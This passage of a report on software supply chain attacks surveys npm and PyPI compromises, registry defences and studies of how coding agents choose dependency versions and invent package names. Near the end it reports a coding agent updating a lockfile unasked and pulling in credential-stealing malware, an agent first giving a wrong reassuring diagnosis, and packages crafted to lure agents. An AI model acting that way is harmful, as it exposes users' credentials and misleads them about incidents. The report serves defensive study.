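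Update tools try to serve both needs by letting security fixes skip the waiting period for ordinary releases. Nesbitt (2026), in *package manager trends*, finds this exception in Dependabot, Renovate and Hex, the package manager for Elixir. The exception works when a published advisory identifies the flaw. Some maintainers, like those of Linux, fix flaws quietly to avoid alerting attackers, but a model that reads the changed code may still detect the flaw. A bot treats such a release like any other new version, so it delays the fix for the usual waiting period.

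## The view that the weakness lies with maintainers' accounts and registries

Cooldowns and quick security fixes both deal with versions already on the registry. Some people would rather address how malicious releases get there. They think it matters little whether a person, a bot or an agent runs the update, because the harm begins when one stolen account or one person's misplaced trust is enough to send code to millions of machines, where much of it can run as soon as it arrives. They would fix publishing and installation before restricting bots or agents.

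A blogger who writes as insanitybit argued for this view in November 2025, in reply to a post that recommended cooldowns for everyone. Most of the attacks discussed in that post relied on stolen credentials, or on install and build steps with far more access than they needed. The blogger considers these old problems with old solutions. Registries could require a second login factor that attackers cannot phish. Package managers such as npm could run installations in a sandbox, which stops a program from reading arbitrary files or contacting arbitrary servers. A package would have to declare what access it needs, as browser extensions do, and users would have to approve any additional access before an update could get it.

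The best argument for starting with maintainers' accounts and registries is that there are few break-ins. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reviewed GitHub's notices of npm malware from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. These came from only 33 incidents, and 17 waves of attacks accounted for all but 16 of the packages. The study groups packages into waves by timing, so one wave may combine unrelated attacks. Even so, a registry that had prevented a few dozen break-ins would have protected every project downstream, including those whose owners don't know about cooldowns.

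Some break-ins are also cheap. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that one commenter bought the lapsed email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. The commenter could then have reset the author's password and sent code to roughly 70,000 companies.

Better logins and sandboxes would stop many thieves. But some of the best-known attackers never stole anything to get in.

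### event-stream: a project handed to a stranger

In 2018 Dominic Tarr maintained event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data. It had nearly two million downloads a week, but Tarr no longer used it. When someone known only as right9ctrl emailed to offer help, Tarr handed over the project, including the right to publish it.

On 9 September, right9ctrl released a version with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at that point. The malicious version of flatmap-stream followed on 5 October. Its code became active only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal users' funds. Everywhere else, its only noticeable effect was a warning about an outdated function. On 20 November a developer who had looked into the warning raised the alarm, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version was released.

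event-stream's version range for flatmap-stream accepted newer releases, so right9ctrl could deliver the malicious code without changing event-stream again. Projects that resolved their dependency versions afresh received it without anyone deciding to update. A lockfile from before September would have kept the code out, but a stronger login would not have, because right9ctrl was the rightful owner of the account. One of the remedies insanitybit lists, telling a package's users when its maintainers change, might have helped.

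### XZ Utils: trust earned over two years

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it. Its longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches. The next spring, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else take over. Collin replied that XZ was a hobby project, mentioned his long-term ill health, and suggested that Jia Tan might take a larger role. Investigators now suspect that the complaints were part of the same operation. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

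Version 5.6.0, published on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden it in files that looked like test data and altered the build scripts to add it to the finished program, so a reviewer who read only the ordinary source code would have missed it. The backdoor targeted the software that handles remote logins and would have let whoever controlled it run commands on affected machines.

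Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by luck. While measuring performance on a development version of Debian, he noticed that logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ and published the discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

Update bots had little to do with this case. People who assemble Linux distributions chose the new version, and Jia Tan had urged some of them to hurry. The new version reached development and test releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

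### Shai-Hulud and its successors: theft that spreads itself

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself to new victims), appeared on npm in September 2025. It searched each machine that installed an infected package for credentials, including tokens that let a program publish without a person logging in. It then used the credentials it found to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, according to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

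A second version appeared in November. Datadog counted 796 compromised packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This version could destroy files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data.

In May 2026, people claiming a connection to a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Copycats followed, and by October the commentator Trent was arguing in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) that such worms had gone from novel to ordinary within the year.

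That May, one attack hit TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), citing the project's post-mortem, reports that 84 malicious versions were published in six minutes. A pull request from outside the project contaminated files shared by its automated builds, and the project's release process then published the malware, so the attacker did not need a maintainer's password. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker had begun preparing only the day before. An outside researcher noticed the releases after about 20 minutes, and the maintainers marked them as deprecated within the hour. But deprecation only adds a warning, and npm did not remove the files until later that evening.

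The largest of these attacks for which detailed timings exist is ChainDrop, on 4 August 2026. It started with keyv, a library for storing data, whose maintainer had lost control of a GitHub account. Microsoft thinks stolen credentials were the likely way in. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives a timeline for the security company StepSecurity:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds the first malicious change to keyv's repository |
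| 09:35 | The project's release process publishes the malicious version |
| 10:17 | Someone raises the first public alarm |
| About 11:15 | npm returns keyv to a clean version |
| 13:20 | The worm has reached 433 packages beyond the first 11 |

keyv itself was dangerous for about 100 minutes, but the worm was already publishing other packages three minutes after it appeared. Those 433 packages suggest more break-ins than there probably were. Five groups of packages, each sharing an owner's name as a prefix, account for 363 of them, so a small number of stolen credentials may have done most of the work.

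Totals for the whole attack vary. StepSecurity had found 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions by that evening. The security company Aikido later reported 868 packages and 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline figure of 1,300 packages appears to be Aikido's count of versions.

Few of the victims had chosen to install keyv. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that it usually arrives through ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, which depends on keyv through two other packages. Automated builds suit such a worm especially well because they install packages with nobody watching and may also hold the credentials for publishing others. Microsoft found that the worm behaved differently on build servers, where it stayed inside the running job to reach those credentials. Microsoft gives no figure for how many infections began with an update bot or a coding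 agent.

### colors and faker: harm from the rightful maintainer

Marak Squires wrote colors, which adds colour to text in a terminal, and faker, which generates realistic test data. In January 2022 Squires emptied faker of its code and published a version of colors with an endless loop that made programs using it print gibberish and never finish. Squires had complained for more than a year that large companies were profiting from unpaid work.

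Tanaka and colleagues group the two packages with node-ipc, another npm package whose maintainer published a destructive update as a protest. A maintainer who decides to do this needs no preparation. colors had more than 20 million downloads a week, and the sabotaged release reached other people's tools within hours because they accepted a range of versions. But the sabotage was obvious, and users had a clean version again within days.

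No login security would have prevented this, because the account's owner published the code. A sandbox would have blocked access to passwords, but the loop didn't try to read any, and it would still have hung the program.

### Fast theft and patient infiltration

| Case | How the attacker could publish | Visible preparation | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | The maintainer handed over the project | About a month | 52 days |
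| XZ Utils | Earned the maintainer's trust | More than two years | 34 days until disclosure |
| TanStack | Misused the release process | About a day | Under an hour until the warning, longer until removal |
| keyv | Took over a GitHub account | About half an hour | About 100 minutes |
| colors | Already owned it | None | Days |

Malicious releases published with stolen credentials are usually removed quickly. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such attacks from 2018 to 2026, including samples from the Shai-Hulud waves. The attacker held only a publishing token in half of them and the maintainer's whole account in the other half. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most two and a half days. An attacker has to act quickly because the real owner may notice at any moment, and a worm that republishes hundreds of packages in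 a morning is hard to miss. StepSecurity says its monitoring flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes of each publication.

Nobody could do that for event-stream or XZ, because the attacker was the maintainer or one of the maintainers. Both attackers also kept their code inactive on machines they were not targeting. A project that waited a week before each update would have escaped every theft with a known removal time in Santos-Grueiro's sample. It would still have accepted the malicious flatmap-stream on 12 October, 45 days before npm removed it, and the XZ backdoor on 2 March, 27 days before Freund's announcement. insanitybit also doubts that a delay would have helped against XZ.

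These two cases are too few to show how common infiltration is. Researchers can count only the attacks that somebody found, and patient attackers try to avoid being found, so thefts are probably overrepresented in any list of incidents. The known cases do show that fixing the accounts takes several different measures. Phishing-resistant logins protect maintainers like keyv's, but they don't help when a maintainer gives a project away. Requiring a second person's approval would not have been enough at XZ if that person was Jia Tan.

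### How far the registries have got

GitHub has adopted much of this programme for npm. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, it said it would allow publishing only with a second login factor, with a token that expires within seven days, or through trusted publishing. By July 2026, according to GitHub, npm was also blocking the most important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changed the email address or used a recovery code, to give the real owner time to object. With a new option called staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, so credentials stolen from a build server are no longer enough to publish it.

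The most direct answer to the worms is that npm 12 blocks install scripts by default. Robert calls this the first break with npm's old behaviour in sixteen years and notes that pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, made the same decision in January 2025. npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before ChainDrop. ChainDrop relied mainly on install scripts and could still use them wherever nobody had upgraded npm. Even a fix like this has to reach millions of machines as an update that a person or a program installs.

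It also doesn't cover everything. Marinho found that ChainDrop had left files in keyv's repository that ran when a developer's editor or coding agent opened a copy of the project, without any installation. The registry's defences can fail too. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that a flaw in npm's trusted publishing exposed more than 1,500 packages to takeover before GitHub fixed it. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September the security company Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud payload that npm's malware scanning had missed, even though researchers had already documented it.

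### Why delivery still matters

If takeovers will keep happening, the damage from each one depends on how quickly the compromised version reaches users. Stable Linux distributions, which hold back new versions for much longer than a month, never shipped the XZ backdoor. People usually cite XZ to show that waiting is useless, and a delay of a week or a month would have failed. One commenter in the debate that InfoQ describes attributes the relative safety of Linux distributions to the combination of having few people who can push an update and a delay before users get it.

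The difficulty with delaying updates is that someone has to install new releases first. Freund found the backdoor because a development version of Debian already included it, and insanitybit asks whether slower adoption would have meant fewer victims or just a later discovery. This matters less for thefts that are easy to detect, because security companies inspect new releases without waiting for ordinary users to be infected.

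A worm's spread depends on both how many machines install an infected package and what share of them hold credentials for publishing other packages. Suppose that 200 machines install an infected package before npm removes it, and that 1% of them hold such credentials. Each infected publisher then infects two more on average, and after six rounds the worm has reached 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 publishers. If slower updating reduces the 200 machines to 50, each publisher infects only 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak ends after about two publishers in total. Registries would achieve the same result by reducing the share of machines with usable credentials from 1% to 0.25%.

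Real outbreaks are less uniform, since some publishers own one package and others own a hundred. But because the two numbers multiply, modest improvements in both may stop a worm that neither improvement would stop alone. insanitybit may have moved towards this view. In August 2026 a commenter with the same name defended cooldowns, arguing that they give scanners time to work and do not depend on anyone recognising the latest malware.

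Coding agents could raise both numbers if they choose new versions often and run with a developer's own credentials.

### The strain on maintainers

Attackers took advantage of Tarr's loss of interest and of Collin's poor health and lack of time. Squires, who was angry about working for nothing, did the damage himself. Anything that wears maintainers down, as AI-written bug reports can, is therefore a security problem.

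The clearest evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Someone had to read every report to tell which were real. In January 2026 the project announced that it would stop paying rewards for reports, partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Yet in 2025 Stenberg also praised a researcher whose AI-assisted tools had found dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Unlike the people who sent junk, this researcher knew what to do with the tools' results. One project's experience is not enough to show whether maintainers gain or lose overall, and it concerns bug reports more than proposed code.

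npm's new protections require more time from the same maintainers. According to InfoQ, the changes that apply automatically are moderate, while the strongest, trusted publishing and staged publishing, are optional and unevenly adopted. With staged publishing, a maintainer has to be available to approve each release. Commenters disagreed even about the 72-hour freeze, because a maintainer who is ill or travelling may not check their email for three days, and attackers tend to strike on Fridays.

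## Do coding agents choose dependencies less safely than people?

In the main comparison with people, coding agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities one and a half times as often, though they did so in fewer than one choice in 40. Researchers can count these choices because every package that an agent adds or updates leaves a line in a manifest. Newer experiments suggest that how safely an agent chooses depends heavily on whether it looks a version up or writes it from memory.

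### Known-vulnerable versions in 2,807 projects

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, all from 2,807 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The researchers reconstructed each manifest before and after the pull request and found 117,062 dependency changes, 53,277 by agents and 63,785 by people. Nearly half of the agents' changes added a package, and the rest removed a package or changed its version.

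The researchers searched a database of security notices for every version that an author added or switched to. They counted a flaw only if the notice was already public when the author opened the pull request, so a careful author could have avoided it.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions chosen (additions and updates) | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
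| Share of these with a fixed version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

The gap in the second row means that agents chose about eight more vulnerable versions per thousand choices than people did. The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo, because more than a third of their vulnerable choices required a major upgrade to fix, compared with about one in eight of people's. A major upgrade may force a project's owners to rewrite some of their own code.

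The most serious flaws were about equally common in both groups. Agents' choices brought in 290 flaws rated critical and people's brought in 305, or between seven and eight per thousand choices for each group (one version can have several flaws). The extra flaws in agents' choices had lower ratings, mainly moderate.

### How the net effect comes about

Singla and colleagues found that people removed or replaced 1,975 dependency versions with known vulnerabilities and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316. Agents removed or replaced 826 and introduced 924, a net increase of 98.

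Most of the difference comes from how often each group fixed vulnerable versions. If agents had chosen vulnerable versions only as often as people did, they would have introduced about 617 instead of 924, for a net effect of about +209. When people removed or updated a dependency, they got rid of a vulnerable version 5.85% of the time, compared with 2.82% for agents. If agents had matched people's rate but still introduced 924 vulnerable versions, they would have fixed about 1,714, for a net effect of about +790.

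How many flaws an author fixes depends heavily on the task. An agent told to build a new booking form has no reason to change an old, vulnerable package elsewhere in the project, while a maintainer clearing out old dependencies may remove dozens. The net effect therefore reflects the work agents did in these projects more than their judgement. The rate of 2.46% against 1.64% is better evidence of judgement because it covers only cases where the author had to pick a version, but the task can affect that too.

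### How fair the comparison is

Singla and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They use people's pull requests as context for the agents' figures and do not test the difference between the two rates statistically. People's pull requests were often much larger, with the largest quarter adding at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents. They also contained nearly ten dependency changes on average, while agents' contained fewer than two. With batches this large, a few pull requests can strongly affect the total. For example, if one maintainer deleted an abandoned part of a project along with 50 vulnerable dependencies, that would account for 50 of the 1,975 fixes.

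The human group may also include pull requests opened by bots or undisclosed agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers 349,156 pull requests for the files that configure servers and cloud services. Bots had opened about a third of those that appeared as human in GitHub's records. Agents that left no disclosure had opened 2.6 times as many pull requests as agents that disclosed themselves. Singla and colleagues used different data, so these proportions may not apply to their study, but they do not mention checking for bots or undisclosed agents.

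Misclassifying automated updates as human could bias the comparison in either direction. If the human group included some of Dependabot's security updates, which replace versions with known vulnerabilities, people would look better at fixing flaws than they are. Updates by undisclosed agents would instead make people and agents look more alike than they are.

The agent versions studied are also old. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the collection that the pull requests came from, which ends on 1 August 2025. Copilot, Devin and Codex made 87% of the agents' dependency changes, and Claude Code made less than 3%. The same products now run on much newer models, so the 2.46% figure may no longer describe them. People's habits have probably changed less since then.

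### How often agents add a package at all

Twist and Zhang (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same collection in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Of the 26,760 agent pull requests they examined in four programming languages, only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. The share was highest for C# (6.1%) and Python (2.8%), and close to zero for Go and JavaScript (including TypeScript). The new packages were mostly tools for testing and development, which usually don't become part of the finished program.

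When agents added a dependency, they specified a version 75% of the time. Twist and Zhang contrast this with earlier research on conversations with language models, which found that only about 9% of exchanges about libraries mentioned a version. They suggest that agents do better because agents can see the whole project and edit its manifest.

The two studies found very different numbers of new dependencies added by agents, although they examined largely overlapping sets of pull requests. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128, while Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but the biggest discrepancy seems to be in JavaScript. npm packages make up 71.8% of all the changes they found, whereas Twist and Zhang found only 95 new dependencies in JavaScript and TypeScript, all in nine pull requests.

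Nine pull requests that each add more than ten packages look like brand-new projects. When an agent adds one package to an existing manifest, the record of the change shows only the altered line and a few lines around it, which may not be enough for a program to tell a dependency from some other setting. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their method can miss cases without enough context. If it missed such cases here, the true share is well above 1.3%, and their figure is weak evidence that agents rarely add packages.

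Twist and Zhang consider it good practice to name a version in the manifest because this makes the project easier to reproduce, so the 75% also doesn't show that the versions are safe. Their safety depends on where the agent got the version numbers.

### Versions from memory

A language model without tools can only recall version numbers from its training data. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 1,000 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and told them to note a version beside each package they used. Depending on the model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months.

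The models also tended to choose the same old versions. Three quarters of the notes for requests, a Python package for fetching web pages, named version 2.31.0, although the package has had more than 50 releases. According to Wang and colleagues, this is probably because older versions appear in far more code and documentation than recent ones, and a model reproduces the version that appears most often in its training data, even if the data also includes a newer one. This would also explain why models choose versions with published flaws. Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found had been publicly disclosed before the model's training data ended.

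Between 37% and 56% of the tasks had at least one known-vulnerable version. That range overstates how often the models themselves chose a vulnerable version, because where a model gave no version, the researchers assumed that the user would get the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known flaws. In a separate test in which the models wrote a manifest, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 packages, yet 281 of the 1,000 tasks contained a known flaw. At least about 105 of those tasks must therefore have had a flaw in a release that was then the newest.

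Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them current version information greatly reduced the number of known flaws. This fits the idea that missing information contributes more to the models' unsafe choices than a lack of caution does.

### Versions that an agent looks up

Coding agents can get that information themselves. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues covering six ecosystems, agents took the newest release from npm but always wrote old versions of GitHub Actions. The researchers wrote one task for each of the ten most-downloaded packages in every ecosystem, such as setting up a Python project for heavy matrix computations. Each agent attempted each task three times. They excluded runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, often because it wrote the feature itself.

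| Ecosystem | Stale with Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Go | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

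The totals depend heavily on the mix of ecosystems. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

For Go, Rust and Python, as for npm, the agents mostly used commands that look up the newest release. Java's Maven has no commonly used command that does this. Opus checked the Maven registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14. In its other runs, DeepSeek wrote version numbers from memory, and in all three runs of one task it chose version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose newest release was 6.1.3.

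An agent that looks up a version may still not choose the newest one. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found the newest release of a database driver but chose an older one "for predictability". But some old versions were sensible. In one task, both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language because the project had to run on Java 7.

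Sharma and colleagues measured only whether a version was stale. They did not check which stale versions had known flaws, and no people attempted the same tasks, so their 29% and 39% can't be compared with the 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found. People also leave many old versions in place, as Datadog's median of 278 days shows. But that figure is for dependencies that have aged inside a project, whereas an agent working from memory can add a version that is already years old.

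The table suggests that the older comparison may be out of date. Singla and colleagues studied mainly npm packages, for which the newer agents always chose the newest release. If that holds beyond 17 runs, current agents may introduce fewer known flaws from npm than agents did in 2025, and perhaps fewer than people do.

### Correcting an agent as it writes

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks dependency versions when an agent writes them. Claude Code and OpenCode let users attach a program that runs before the agent acts and can block the action. When the agent tries to save a manifest, YUL reads the new text and looks up the latest release of every dependency. If a listed version is stale, YUL blocks the change and returns a message with the version to use. The agent then tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt. It does the same for install commands that name an old version.

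YUL also checks whether a version range includes the newest release. When the newest release of the data package pandas was 3.0.6, YUL accepted a manifest that allowed version 2 or later and rejected one that allowed only versions below 3.

The researchers repeated all 360 runs with YUL in place. Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the newest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek first wrote a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the newest release in 52 of them (96%). These figures measure whether the agent ended on the latest release, not whether the finished program worked, and the two can differ after a major upgrade.

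Two of the three failures with Opus occurred because YUL could not read an unusual section of a Rust manifest. In the third, the agent kept an older version for compatibility. Both failures with DeepSeek occurred because YUL's messages named releases newer than anything in DeepSeek's training data. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated these messages as a possible prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text that an agent reads. In most of these runs it eventually accepted the correction, sometimes after checking it against GitHub. In one it rejected the correction, stating that version 7 of an action did not exist.

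Opus never raised this suspicion. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode passes them on as ordinary errors with no stated origin. DeepSeek was wrong about YUL, but its caution had some basis, since an attack might also look like an unexplained message telling an agent to install an unfamiliar version.

### Why the newest version can be the wrong one

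YUL treats the latest release as correct, but during the three hours of the axios attack, the latest release was the malicious 1.14.1. An agent that looked up axios then would have chosen that version, and YUL would have accepted it. If an agent had written the previous, clean version from memory, YUL's rule would have blocked it and recommended the malicious one.

Habits that protect agents from old flaws can thus expose them to new malicious releases, and vice versa. On npm and PyPI, the agents in the experiment avoided old flaws but would have been among the first to install a malicious release. With Maven, DeepSeek's outdated memory would often have kept it from installing a new malicious release, but would have left it with whatever flaws the old version contained.

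The agents referred to GitHub Actions by movable labels such as v4 when the newest release was v7.0.1. A project that uses such a label can be three major versions behind and still receive malicious code if an attacker moves the label. When YUL corrected these labels, it replaced them with the commit hash of the latest release, which reduces both risks unless that release is already malicious.

Agents are much more likely to choose a version with a known flaw than a malicious one. If attackers compromise a package once in a year for 3.1 hours, the median in Santos-Grueiro's sample of thefts, an agent that installs its newest release at a random time that year has about a one in 2,800 chance of getting the malicious version. Most packages are never compromised. About one in 41 of the versions that agents chose in 2025 had a known flaw. Known flaws are not necessarily the worse risk, though,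 because a malicious release does harm far more reliably.

Malicious releases also hit many agents at once, because agents that look up the same package in the same hour all get the same version. A cooldown, which delays the use of new releases, would guard against this, but it conflicts with a rule to always use the newest version.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. Trying to install it normally gives an error, but anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, publish malicious packages under those names and wait for someone to follow a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

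Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first large study of package names invented by models. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

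An attacker has to predict which package name a model will invent, so how often a name recurs matters more than how many names are invented. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name appeared in all ten runs, and for 39% it never reappeared. Many of these names therefore recur often enough for an attacker to find and register them.

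Some evidence already suggested that people would install packages that models made up. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, so he published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Automated systems may account for many of those downloads, so we don't know how many people followed a model's advice.

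Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models in the first study. DeepSeek, the only open model, did no worse than the others. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

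Smaller models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, mostly small open ones, invented 24.7% of their Python package names on average. Giving them retrieved reference material reduced this to 11.5%. The wording of the request also matters. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), Raj and Sahu found that models running on a user's own computer invented package names in 0 to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73% of tasks designed to provoke the mistake.

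These rates depend on how researchers count. Python programs often import a package under a name that differs from its registry name, so a correct program can seem to use a package that doesn't exist. Churilov first reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, then checked every name against the live registries and lowered the rates by about a fifth.

So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months in 2026, with no detectable effect on whether names were taken. By the end of that time, only 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names were in use. One of the 25 had contained malware. The others may be harmless, since researchers and registries also reserve names as a precaution, but Churilov did not inspect most of them. More worryingly, the models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware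 before the registries removed them.

Churilov didn't study coding agents that can look packages up, so none of these rates applies directly to them. If an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails, and the agent can search for the right one. YUL also blocks nonexistent packages. In one test, Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. Claude Code followed the instruction, and YUL stopped the change.

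But both safeguards work only while the name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds and YUL finds a package with a latest release. An agent that works by trial and error then has less reason to doubt its guess, because the package exists. Spracklen and colleagues make the same objection to any defence that only compares names with a registry's list.

People also get names wrong, and attackers have registered common misspellings of popular packages for more than a decade. More than half of Churilov's 104 shared names are one character away from a real package, so many look like typing errors. Without a test that gives people the same questions, it is hard to tell whether models make such mistakes more often. But attackers with access to a model can discover its mistakes more easily, because they can ask it thousands of questions and collect the names it invents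 instead of guessing which misspellings people will type.

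## What part agents played in known compromises

Coding agents were involved in many of the supply chain attacks of 2025 and 2026, but rarely because an agent chose to install something malicious. More often, attackers exploited an agent to reach a package's publishing credentials, or their malware used agents on machines it had already infected. The clearest case of an agent's own decision letting malware in is also one of the smallest, a single experiment at an unnamed company in March 2026.

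One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the same malicious code would still have run on the same machine if a developer had done the work by hand, or if the project had used an update bot instead of an agent. The answers are estimates, because nobody can rerun an incident, but some accounts are detailed enough to make them fairly firm.

### LiteLLM: a refreshed lockfile and an editor plugin

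LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the package registry PyPI. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the project's GitHub page had no matching release for 1.82.8, so the attacker had probably uploaded it directly to PyPI. The harmful code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, collected passwords and keys, and tried to send them to the attacker.

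At a company that GitGuardian helped, the malware arrived when a coding agent, working on a machine-learning experiment that used LiteLLM, decided to update the lockfile. Otherwise, the experiment would have kept its older version of LiteLLM. An update bot probably would not have changed the version, because the company did not monitor the project at all. A developer updating the lockfile by hand would have received the malware only by doing so before PyPI removed it that day.

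This is the best public example of an agent amplifying an attack, but the evidence is limited because GitGuardian describes the case in a few sentences and doesn't explain why the agent updated the lockfile. If the user had asked for something that needed newer packages, a person doing the same task might have run the same command.

A laptop at FutureSearch, an AI company, downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release within minutes of its publication, without a model selecting it. The engineer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reconstructs the events from the laptop's logs. Version 1.82.8 was published at 10:52 UTC. At 10:58, Cursor reconnected to a plugin that gave its agent access to outside tools. The command that starts the plugin downloaded its dependencies, including the new LiteLLM. The engineer's own project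 was safe because it accepted only LiteLLM versions below 1.77.3, but that limit didn't apply to the plugin.

Cursor started the plugin in the background without being asked, but a person who started it by hand at 10:58 would have got the same release. Developers install such plugins largely for agents to use, so agents can increase the number of fresh installs even when no model decides to install anything. An update bot could not have caused or prevented this infection, because the download changed no manifest or lockfile in the project.

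A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Each copy started further copies, until about 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. The engineer then asked Claude Code to find out what had happened. Claude Code first concluded that the processes were not malware and that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. When the engineer told it to keep looking, it concluded that an update to Cursor was the cause. It identified the malicious package at 11:40, 27 minutes after the investigation began, and then confirmed in an isolated environment that PyPI was still offering the same file.

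The engineer emailed PyPI at about noon, and a public warning was circulating by 12:04, 72 minutes after the upload. The malicious versions were gone by that evening. FutureSearch argues that agents now let developers without security training raise warnings like this much faster. That seems right in this case, and an early warning protects people who have not yet installed the release. But a less persistent user might have accepted Claude Code's first answer, which was reassuring but wrong.

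### PromptMink: packages written to attract agents

The LiteLLM attacker altered a trusted package, while the attackers in the PromptMink campaign published new ones as bait. Pezo (2026) describes PromptMink in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, which attributes the campaign to a North Korean group.

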